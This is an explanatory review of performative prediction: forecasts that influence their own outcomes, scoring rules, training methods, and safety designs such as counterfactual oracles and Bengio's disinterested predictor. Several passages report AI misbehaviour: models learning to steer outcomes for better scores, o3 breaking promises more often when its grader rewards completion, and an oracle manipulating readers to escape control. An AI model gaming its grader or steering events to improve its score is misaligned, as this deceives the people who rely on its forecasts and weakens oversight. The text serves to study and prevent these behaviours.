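Hudson avoids having to specify utility by using two or more forecasters. Each forecaster's loss is their own Brier loss (or another strictly proper loss) minus the average loss of the others, so the losses add up to zero. If one forecaster steers the decision towards an option that is easy to forecast, it is easier for the others to forecast too, and the gain cancels out.

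The decision-maker also needs a rule for combining the forecasts. Under Hudson's *optimistic* rule, the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast given for each option, then picks the option that looks best. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own forecasts), the decision-maker picks the truly best option and every forecast for it is honest.

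The example with A and B shows why false forecasts don't last. Suppose that both forecasters report 0.2 for A, so the decision-maker picks B and each forecaster has a loss of zero. If one of them instead reports the true probability, 0.5, the decision-maker picks A. The honest forecaster then has an expected Brier loss of 0.25, which is 0.09 lower than the other's 0.34. Now suppose that both report 0.6 for B. If either switches to the true probability, 0.25, the optimistic decision-maker still picks B because of the other's forecast. The honest forecaster then has an expected loss of 0.1875, compared with the other's 0.31.

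The table compares the incentives in this example under each scheme. The second row assumes the decision-maker picks the option with the higher forecast nine times in ten, and the last row assumes an honest rival.

| Forecaster's loss | Honest forecasts | A misreported as 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier loss on the chosen option | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Brier loss divided by the option's probability | 0.4375 | 0.5275 |
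| 1 for a failure, plus a fifth of the Brier loss | 0.55 | 0.7875 |
| Brier loss minus the rival's | 0 | 0.09 |

When two forecasters disagree, an optimistic decision-maker ignores half of the information, which few people would want to do. Hudson shows that averaging two forecasters' reports also keeps them honest, under a standard assumption about the decision-maker's preferences. With three or more forecasters, one honest forecaster may not be able to outweigh the others, so the result holds only if forecasters can change their reports together or if the decision-maker occasionally leaves out a forecaster at random. Hudson also proves that every scoring rule that produces this kind of honesty and treats all outcomes alike is zero-sum, so an employer is unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident.

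The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true chances. Hudson tested the idea without this assumption, using small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions. Two slightly different versions of the same network competed. The competing networks became more accurate about all the actions during training. Networks trained only on their own accuracy learned to influence which action was chosen, and their forecasts became less accurate across the full set. This was a toy test with randomly generated probabilities and preferences, and Hudson says that tests on realistic data and a theory for forecasters with different information are still needed.

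Hudson's theorems concern conditional forecasts, but competition can also help when a forecast affects the event directly. Suppose that two newspapers print forecasts x and y for the bank, and that the chance of a run depends on their average: 0.3 + 0.5(x + y)/2. The first newspaper's expected Brier loss minus the second's works out as

(0.5x² − 0.6x) − (0.5y² − 0.6y).

This difference is lowest at x = 0.6, the self-consistent forecast, whatever y is. A newspaper that prints 100% against a rival's 60% loses by 0.08, because its forecast makes a run more predictable for both newspapers but is itself much further from the actual chance. The calculation assumes a linear response and readers who give both newspapers equal weight.

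### Forecasts that nobody reads

A forecast can't affect an event if nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use this fact to design a method for an AI system that answers questions. They assume the worst case, in which the system is intelligent enough to manipulate its readers into releasing it from their control. Their *counterfactual oracle* occasionally has its answer hidden from everyone. Once the outcome is known, a device scores the hidden answer with a proper scoring rule. Whenever people see the answer, the system has already shut down with a reward of zero.

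The system can therefore earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Its best answer is the probability (or expected value) of the outcome if nobody reads the forecast. The answer cannot affect the outcome in that case, so the usual proof that honesty is best applies again. The method does not require a known response function or utility.

A prediction that is accurate when nobody reads it can be wrong when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a simple neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody sees the prediction, each company makes a fixed profit. When people see it, the company makes 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the prediction. If the fixed profit is 6, the trained network predicts 6, and the company makes 7.8 when people see the prediction. The self-consistent prediction would be 10.5. The network's error on hidden predictions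 fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not.

This is Chan's standard of honesty, which compares a forecast with the event's chance before anyone has read the forecast. Whether this standard suits the reader depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false, because they intend to prevent the harm. A government that asks how many Covid-19 cases to expect if it does nothing is better served by a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it than by a self-consistent forecast, which might not exist. A depositor deciding whether to trust a bank today needs the chance that it fails after everyone else has read the newspaper.

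The method also restricts what people can ask, because the device has to be able to score the answer. A question about whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is hidden. People must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question when the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second answer. And the system learns only from hidden answers, which are rare by design. The 2021 design avoids this last problem by hiding answers only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning, but the system's answers then depend on how good that model is.

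Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the system to a short list of answers that they have judged safe. This limits the damage an answer can do but doesn't make the answer honest. They warn against using this design when naming an unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely, as when the system is asked which share will rise most and investors will buy whatever share it names.

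Hospitals can do something similar with existing data. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that a model predicting whether treatment is futile should give less weight to deaths that followed earlier predictions of futility. The model could also learn from patients whose doctors had no AI prediction or treated them despite a prediction of futility. This leaves less data to learn from, and the patients whom doctors treated despite such a prediction may differ from the others in ways the records don't show.

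### Forecasts that match outcomes and explain nothing

Suppose that one of these repairs works and the forecasts match what happens. Perdomo sets a demanding version of this standard, under which no test from a chosen collection can tell the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the forecast probabilities. A test here is any function c of the facts of the case and the forecast p. Forecasts pass if the average of

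c × (outcome − p)

is close to zero for every test. If the only test is the constant 1, the forecasts just have to be right on average. With more tests, they also have to be right within every group of cases that the tests pick out, such as all patients over 60 with a forecast of 30%.

To find such forecasts, the forecaster uses an algorithm that keeps its errors unrelated to the tests even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. It therefore also works when outcomes merely react to the forecasts. After n rounds of publishing forecasts and observing outcomes, the forecaster keeps all n models and picks one at random for each new case. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Perdomo also proves that if the tests include the forecasts of some set of rival models, the resulting predictor is performatively stable relative to that set, meaning that none of those models would better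 fit the data that its forecasts produce.

Passing every such test doesn't make forecasts informative. In Perdomo's example, the chance of the event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most one half, and one percentage point below it otherwise. No single forecast is self-consistent, but a forecaster who chooses at random between one half and a number just above it passes every continuous test to any desired accuracy.

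| Forecast | Chance of the event | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ½ or just above, at random | about ½ | about 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The forecasts that exactly match the truth have the highest loss and are no better than guessing a fair coin toss. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are off by only one percentage point and predict the event almost perfectly. An employer who insisted on an exact match would reject them in favor of an uninformative forecast, which is a good reason to tolerate small errors.

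Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to steer events as well as predict them accurately. But the Brier loss gives no reason to steer toward one outcome over the other, since forecasts of 0 and 1 score equally well here. Perdomo points out that the theory allows other losses, including ones that reward a desired outcome. An employer who chooses such a loss has to specify utility again.

### Accurate forecasts and harmful decisions

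Users can also do harm with a forecast whose measured accuracy holds up or improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would have benefited.

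Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 70% chance of survival with or without radiotherapy. The others have a 50% chance with it and a 30% chance without it. At first the centre treats everyone. Doctors usually check such a model by its *discrimination*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half.

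| Stage | Forecast for fast-growing tumours | Survival of these patients | Survival of all patients | Discrimination | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the centre uses the model | 50% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| After it uses the model | 50% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| After retraining | 30% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.21 |

The model's discrimination improves because the decision widens the difference between the two groups. The Brier loss at first stays the same because one group's forecasts get worse while its outcomes become more predictable, and the two effects cancel. Retraining then makes the forecasts honest and lowers the loss. The final model is better than the original on every measure of prediction in the table, even though one patient in ten dies who would have lived.

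A model can also appear to get worse because it helps patients. If doctors give preventive drugs to patients with a high forecast risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, fewer of those patients have heart attacks and the forecasts look less accurate. A hospital that withdrew the model for that reason would lose something that saves lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that one can tell harmful models from helpful ones in a simple setting, where the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. One then needs to know only whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, which of the two earlier policies was in place, and whether discrimination rose or fell. In their simulations, harmful models sometimes improved discrimination by more than 0.1 even when the treatment's effect did not differ greatly between the two groups.

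Calibration is a more sensitive check, because in the example the forecast of 50% no longer matches a survival rate of 30%. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference. For each group of patients, either the treatment stayed the same or it has no effect. A model that helps patients must therefore lose its calibration, at least until someone retrains it.

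Rules with fixed thresholds can make the harm permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose forecast chance of survival is at least 10%, and the model forecasts a lower chance for people who have had a stem-cell transplant. Without ECMO, fewer of them survive, which confirms the forecast. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer gives ECMO to anyone in that group. The forecast is self-consistent, and retraining on the hospital's records will never change it.

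Forecasts for each option would have prevented the harm in the radiotherapy example. Doctors would have known that radiotherapy raises survival from 30% to 50% for patients with fast-growing tumours and makes no difference for the others, so they would have known whom to treat. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models of this kind when the aim is to choose treatments. To find out whether using a model helps, they recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen doctors access to it and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

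## AI predictors trained on accuracy: simulations and experiments

A developer who trains an AI model to forecast is much like an employer who pays an expert for accuracy. Both choose a loss, but the developer also chooses a training method. Two methods that use the same loss can lead to different forecasts, depending on which outcomes they use to compare one forecast with another.

### What each training method rewards

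Suppose a model forecasts runs on many similar banks. If it publishes a forecast of x, the chance of a run is 0.3 + 0.5x. The self-consistent forecast is then 60%, and the forecast with the lowest expected Brier loss is 100%. Suppose also that 40% of such banks had runs before anyone published forecasts. A developer could compare forecasts of 55%, 60% and 65% in three ways.

| Outcomes used for the comparison | Loss of 0.55 | Loss of 0.60 | Loss of 0.65 | Training leads to |
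|---|---|---|---|---|
| An archive from before any forecasts | 0.2625 | 0.2800 | 0.3025 | 0.4 |
| Outcomes after the model published 0.60 | 0.2425 | 0.2400 | 0.2425 | 0.6 |
| For each forecast, the outcomes after its own publication | 0.2450 | 0.2400 | 0.2350 | 1 |

Training on the archive rewards neither the self-consistent nor the optimal forecast, because the archived outcomes can't respond to anything the model does. A model trained on it forecasts 40%, and if the developer then publishes that forecast, half the banks have runs. Repeatedly retraining on the new outcomes would move the forecast to 50%, then 55%, and eventually towards 60%.

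The slope of the expected loss, 2(x − f(x)) + f′(x)(1 − 2x), explains why the other two rows differ. The first term is the learning term, which holds the chance fixed, and the second is the steering term, which comes from the prediction's effect on the chance. Ordinary training by gradient descent treats each outcome y as a given number and follows the slope of (x − y)², which is 2(x − y) and averages 2(x − f(x)). It therefore leaves out the steering term and settles where x = f(x).

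*Reinforcement learning* tries varied outputs, gives each a numerical reward, and makes those with higher rewards more likely. If each forecast is published and the bank's depositors react to it, the rewards include the effects of steering. At 60% the learning term is zero and the steering term is 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1, so slightly higher forecasts score better and training moves the forecast towards 100%. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe performative prediction as a special case of the reinforcement-learning problem in which the possible models are the actions, the data that follow deployment are the environment's response, and the loss determines the reward.

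Such training may still miss the optimum, because it usually compares forecasts that are close together. One response function described earlier is 0.024 + 0.97x up to x = 0.8 and a constant 0.8 above that. Its honest forecast is 80% and its optimal forecast is 0. If training starts above about 49% and tries only small changes to the forecast, it moves to 80%, because the loss falls along the way. To reach 0, it would have to start below about 49% or try much larger changes.

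Oesterheld and colleagues list methods that lead to self-consistent forecasts because they hold the chance fixed while improving the forecast. Retraining and gradient descent do so under suitable conditions. *No-regret learning*, which drives a forecaster's average regret towards zero, also does so if regret is measured by scoring rivals on the outcomes that followed the forecaster's own predictions. They prove that this average regret vanishes if and only if the average prediction error does. Similarly, they show that equilibrium prices in prediction markets are close to self-consistent if each trader has little weight.

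These methods give a forecaster no reason to prefer one self-consistent forecast to another, so the result can depend on where retraining starts. For the bank with self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, repeated retraining ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above 60%. The first model's initial error can therefore determine whether the bank probably survives. Oesterheld and colleagues regard a forecaster without such a preference as safer than one that optimizes the choice. Lacking the preference removes one motive for harm, but it doesn't make the good outcome more likely.

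| Training method | Outcomes used to compare forecasts | Forecast it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a fixed archive | Outcomes from before deployment | The chance in the archive |
| Repeated retraining or gradient descent | Those that followed the deployed forecast | Self-consistent |
| No-regret learning, as Oesterheld and colleagues define it | Those that followed the forecaster's own predictions | Self-consistent |
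| Reinforcement learning on published forecasts, each with its own outcome | Those that each forecast produced | Optimal |
| Keeping whichever deployed model scored best | Those that each model produced | Optimal |

### How large the misreports are in simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasters who maximize their expected score, and did not train any models. For many response functions, they computed the best report under the Brier loss and compared it with the probability that report produces and with the self-consistent forecast. The results therefore measure the incentive to misreport for a forecaster who has already found the best report.

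In the simulation with two outcomes, the response is a straight line with a slope between 0 and 1 that passes through a chosen self-consistent forecast. For each slope, the researchers found the largest error over all positions of that forecast. The table gives the exact maxima for this linear model, as differences in the chance of the event, alongside the theoretical bounds derived earlier. (Oesterheld and colleagues' own figures are larger by a factor of √2, because they also count the error in the chance that the event won't happen.)

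| Slope | Largest gap between report and resulting chance | Bound | Largest distance from the self-consistent forecast | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 | none |

The bounds are tight up to a slope of 0.5. Above that, the best report is always 0 or 1, and the gap between the report and the chance shrinks as the slope rises, because the chance follows the report more closely. This makes strong influence hard to detect. With a slope of 0.9 and a self-consistent forecast of 50%, a forecaster who reports 100% raises the chance to 95%. Checking these forecasts against outcomes would show an error of only five points, although the forecaster had raised the chance by 45.

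The other simulation had five possible outcomes. The researchers drew five random probability distributions and set the outcomes' chances to a mixture of them, weighted by the forecast. They generated 1,000 such response functions and dropped the 52 for which the search for the best report took more than 120 seconds. They measured distance as the square root of the sum of squared differences across the five outcomes.

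| 948 response functions | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from report to resulting chances | 0.100 | 0.077 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Distance from report to self-consistent forecast | 0.152 | 0.154 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

Moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of 0.100, and moving almost eleven gives 0.152. Unlike in the two-outcome case, the bounds based on the sensitivity of the response were loose, averaging about 0.50, five times the average error. The error depended more on where the self-consistent forecast was than on how strongly the forecast affected the chances, and its correlation with the sensitivity was only 0.31.

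These averages depend on how the researchers sampled the response functions. The lines they fitted to the results imply an average sensitivity of about 0.56, and most published forecasts probably have much less influence than that. The simulation is therefore better evidence that sizeable misreports are common when influence is strong than that they are common in general.

Simulations show where repeated retraining leads when nobody has calculated the best report in advance. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring experiment, retraining converged when applicants reacted weakly to the model and diverged when they reacted strongly. That model changed the evidence about applicants, whereas the forecasts in Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations change the event being forecast.

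Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used synthetic data and a similar simulator to study a model that learns from one case at a time. They compared deploying it after every adjustment with deploying it only after collecting many cases. Frequent deployment generally worked better when the model had little effect on the data, and waiting worked better when the effect was strong.

### Selecting models by their results

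A developer can introduce an incentive to steer without changing the loss. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with simple "unit tests". In each test, the learner can improve its score either in the intended way or by changing its own future data.

In the supervised-learning test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for the current round is zero for each. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both every time gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number every time adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error on the first, for a total of about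 1.25. Predicting zero for both is therefore performatively stable, but predicting zero for the first and just over 0.5 for the second is performatively optimal.

Models trained by ordinary gradient descent passed the test by predicting values near zero. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, many learners predicted more than 0.5. The loss function was the same, but the selection step compared learners by their error on data that each learner's own earlier predictions had shaped.

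The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by ½ in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. The researchers set the algorithm to count only the current reward, so the agent should always defect. Agents without the selection step did so, but many agents with it cooperated.

Krueger and colleagues expected selection based on several rounds to have this effect, but selection after every round had it too, which they traced to a different mechanism. An agent that tends to cooperate now probably cooperated in the previous round, so it is more likely to be receiving the benefit. Selection by current reward therefore favours cooperators, even though the present move can't change the previous one.

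They found the same effect without any selection step in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the average reward of each action. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. As in Greaves's Arrogance case, the agent's present move is a sign of something it doesn't affect, here its own past move. An algorithm that learns from correlations can respond to signs as well as to causes.

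The researchers proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves the learners between parallel copies of the environment, so a learner that makes the next round easier benefits whichever learner comes next. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the original level in both tests, although cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time with ten learners and selection after every round.

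It did not work well in the third experiment, a simulated news service that predicted which article a user would click. Showing an article increased the user's interest in the topic and affected how often that type of user returned. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users more quickly. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. The simulation is evidence that a developer who selects for accuracy can get predictors that become more accurate by changing their audience, but it isn't evidence about real news readers because these effects were built into it.

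Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the score, *revealed* if the learner would acquire that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. Gradient descent on individual forecasts leaves the incentive to steer present but hidden. A developer can unintentionally reveal it by adding a routine step for choosing between models.

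### Language models trained as forecasters

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models to forecast real events, using proper scoring rules as rewards. In almost all of this work, the forecasts could not influence the outcomes during training because the events had already happened.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and later on 100,000 more that were generated. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date, gave a probability, and received the negative Brier loss as its reward. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the best version had a Brier loss of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, and 0.151 for the market price. The researchers also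 calculated what the model would have earned by betting on these questions, but these hypothetical bets moved no prices.

The other projects use much the same approach:

- *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a smaller model on about 50,000 questions with free-form answers, and on 2,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.
- *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses resolved news events, with forecasts made 7 to 90 days ahead.
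- *AlphaBet* (2026) has the model forecast each resolved question on several dates and adds up the scores.

For free-form questions, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning* rewards a model with a Brier score for its stated confidence, plus one point if its answer is correct. The extra point doesn't distort the confidence, because it depends only on the answer. The events had already been decided, but if they were still open and the model could influence them through its answers, it would earn more reward by making its chosen answer come true. Similarly, adding up scores over several dates in *AlphaBet* would reward an early forecast that made the event easier to predict later.

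These models can still give forecasts that are too extreme, for reasons unrelated to influence. Turtel and colleagues first used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. Standard GRPO divides each answer's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. With this division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, 7.9% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%.

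For example, suppose that an event has a 30% chance and the model samples forecasts of 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32. If the event happens, 0.32 scores better than the group's average by 0.028, and if it doesn't, 0.32 scores worse by 0.012. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss cancel, as they should when the forecasts are centred on the true chance. After the division, the two differences become about +1.2 and −1.2. Since the event usually doesn't happen, training then pushes the forecast down, however low it already is. Scoring forecasts by their absolute difference from the outcome has the same fault.

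*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) also warns of this drift towards 0% and 100%, and suggests remedies such as stopping training early. So extreme forecasts alone aren't evidence that a model has learned to steer events. Proper rewards should all lead to the same honest forecast, but they can give different results when training is limited. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* compared five of them with the same model, data and amount of training, and the resulting forecasters differed.

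*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a model may already have seen the answers to resolved questions in its earlier training data, and recommends testing models on questions that were unresolved during training. This problem may lead developers to use open questions instead of archives. The answers to open questions can't leak, but forecasts can influence the outcomes.

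*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training on such outcomes. Every evening its system selects about 500 questions from 72 websites, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F on a given day. The model searches the web and gives a probability. The following evening the system looks up the answers, calculates the Brier rewards and updates the model. On average, it discarded about 36% of the questions because it couldn't find the answers in time. After eight days of training, three small models were generally more accurate and better calibrated.

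The system stores the forecasts until it can score them, and its design does not show them to people whose actions could affect the outcomes. The training method also limits the incentive to steer. Han and colleagues sample four forecasts for each question and use GRPO, so all four are scored against the same outcome. Even if the system published the forecasts and they made the event more predictable, all four would benefit. A forecast can beat the group's average only by being closer to the shared outcome. Without the division that causes overconfidence, the method would therefore reward self-consistent forecasts. Hudson's competing forecasters stay honest for the same reason.

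This protection would disappear if each forecast had its own audience. Suppose a tutoring service told each student their chance of passing an exam and rewarded the model for how well the forecast matched that student's result. Telling some students that they will certainly pass and others that they will certainly fail could make results more predictable, and training could then reinforce such forecasts.

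| Study | Reward | Training questions | Could the forecasts affect the outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Brier | Resolved market questions, plus generated ones | No |
| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* | Brier, plus accuracy for free-form answers | Questions with known answers | No |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* | Five proper rules, compared | Resolved news events | No |
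| *AlphaBet* | Mainly Brier, summed over dates | Resolved questions | No |
| Han and colleagues | Brier | Events of the next day | Only if someone published them |

### Whether a trained forecaster pursues its score

Training can reward accurate forecasts without producing a model that chooses its forecasts to get the reward. Suppose two models do equally well on an archive of bank runs. One estimates the chance of a run from the evidence, and the other outputs whichever number it expects to get the lowest Brier loss. On the archive these are the same number, because a forecast can't change a past outcome. If a newspaper then published their forecasts, the first might print 40% or 60%, depending on whether it took readers' reactions into account. The second would print 100% if publishing that number were sure to cause a run. So knowing that a model was trained on resolved questions isn't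 enough to predict how it will behave when people read its forecasts.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied this difference in language models, though not in forecasters. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can reliably get high rewards without doing this. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically, so they changed the models' beliefs about the grader to tell the two apart.

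They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. The documents described each party's preferences but not how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate an example. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

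| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

These versions came from one reinforcement-learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. As the run continued, beliefs about the grader affected behaviour much more. The same trend appeared across 14 coding evaluations of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, but comparisons between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed little. The method also gave the right answer for models deliberately trained to please a particular party.

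This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it believes its grader wants. Højmark and colleagues limit the conclusion to the kinds of task they tested, and note that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

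Forecasters trained on resolved questions may or may not develop the same tendency, since their training differs from o3's in scale and kind. Researchers could test this by teaching one copy of a forecaster that its grader uses the Brier loss and another copy that its grader scores only calibration, then asking both about events their forecasts could influence. If the forecaster estimates chances from evidence, the two copies would give similar answers, but if it pursues its score, the copy taught about the Brier loss would give more extreme forecasts for self-fulfilling events.

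### Proposals for predictors without goals

Some researchers want to design predictors that have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system called *Scientist AI*. One part generates theories that explain data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The system keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to carry out a plan.

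The proposal treats self-fulfilling predictions as one way goals could re-emerge. A system that maximized its long-run accuracy might benefit from making the world more predictable. Even a system that only tried to be correct might in effect get to choose among several predictions, each of which would come true if made. The proposal therefore fixes the training objective and the data in advance, so that nothing the system causes can improve its training score. Another suggestion is to ask for forecasts of a world in which nobody reads the answer, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle. Another copy of the system could then assess whether publishing the answer would do harm.

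Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop this into a formal argument. They call a predictor *disinterested* if its training gives it no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. The training must be *consequence-invariant*, which means that no part of it may reward or select a predictor because of the effects of deploying its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on the results of the predictor's own forecasts. It also rules out choosing between versions of the model by their errors after deployment, the kind of step that exposed the incentive in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

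The predictor can still predict the effects of its own forecasts. Developers train it to answer questions of the form "what is the chance of a bank run if the system publishes 60%?", which amounts to estimating the response function. Separate, inspectable software then looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(run, given that the system publishes q),

where Q is the predictor's estimate. This is the condition for a self-consistent forecast, with an estimate in place of the true response. The method therefore doesn't depend on repeated retraining, and doesn't need to publish bad forecasts along the way.

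If several forecasts meet the condition, the software chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit. For the bank with self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, it could choose 10% because a run would be harmful. If no forecast meets the condition, the software can choose one that comes closest. If even the closest forecast is far from the resulting chance, as in the social-distancing case, it might be better to withhold the forecast, which the design also allows. Someone still has to decide which outcomes are good, as with the scoring rules that reward good outcomes, but the decision is visible in the software instead of hidden in the incentives of a trained model.

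The estimate of how readers respond to forecasts is a weak point, because data from before deployment contains no reactions to this predictor's forecasts, and readers may react differently once they learn to trust it. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. They also allow developers to use records of what happens after deployment in a later training run, as long as the records enter as ordinary evidence and not as a reward.

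Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized models at any level of training loss. The other is the factor by which training could increase that share. The theorem doesn't establish that the numbers are small, but Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because a harmful plan would need many coordinated errors and nothing in the training favours such a pattern. The argument doesn't cover harms that can easily follow from a single mistaken prediction, such as a bank run that one published forecast might start. In those cases, safety depends mostly on the software that chooses and checks the forecasts.

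The rule against selection is also hard to enforce outside the laboratory. A developer can follow it in every training run and still sell the predictor in a market where customers move to the service with the best record. Comparing records is fair when rival services forecast the same events, because they share the outcomes. But if each service forecasts for its own clients, its record includes the effects of its forecasts on them, and customers would be selecting predictors in the same way population-based training does.

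## Measurements of deployed predictors

How much a forecaster can gain by misreporting depends on the slope of the response. We can't work out from theory which slopes are typical, and few researchers have measured a slope outside a simulation.

### Foresight and influence look alike

Suppose a newspaper gave many similar banks a 60% chance of a run, and 60% of them had runs. The chance may have been 60% whatever the newspaper printed, 0.3 + 0.5x for a forecast of x, or x, in which case any other forecast would also have been accurate. The newspaper's records fit all three possibilities because they show only one point on the response function, and estimating its slope requires at least two.

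Comparing banks that received different forecasts doesn't isolate the forecast's effect, because a model gives different forecasts to banks that differ in other ways. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that if a model always gives the same forecast to cases with the same features, even unlimited records of features, forecasts and outcomes can't reveal the forecast's effect without further assumptions. For example, customers rated as risky by a lender may default because the rating raised their interest rate, or because of the debts that led to the rating. Since the rating is determined by the recorded features, a formula that uses those features and ignores the rating can fit the records as well as the true one.

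The records are more useful in three situations:

- The forecasts contain some randomness, such as noise that a company adds to protect privacy, so similar customers receive different forecasts.
- The model issues labels instead of continuous scores. Customers just above and just below a cut-off are almost alike but receive different labels.
- The model is more complicated than the world. If defaults would otherwise rise in a straight line with debt, and the forecast follows a curve, then a matching curve in the defaults must come from the forecast. This works only if one knows that the underlying relation is simple.

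All three methods require the organisation to have kept its forecasts. Deliberately randomising the forecasts gives the clearest answer, but regulation prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) uses a cut-off between risk labels to study the state's Dropout Early Warning System. The system estimates each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time and labels the student low, moderate or high risk. A high-risk label should make itself less likely to come true, because schools are meant to help those students first. Among about 215,000 eighth-graders, 97% of those labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high risk. The labels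 sorted students well, but these figures don't show whether the labels affected graduation.

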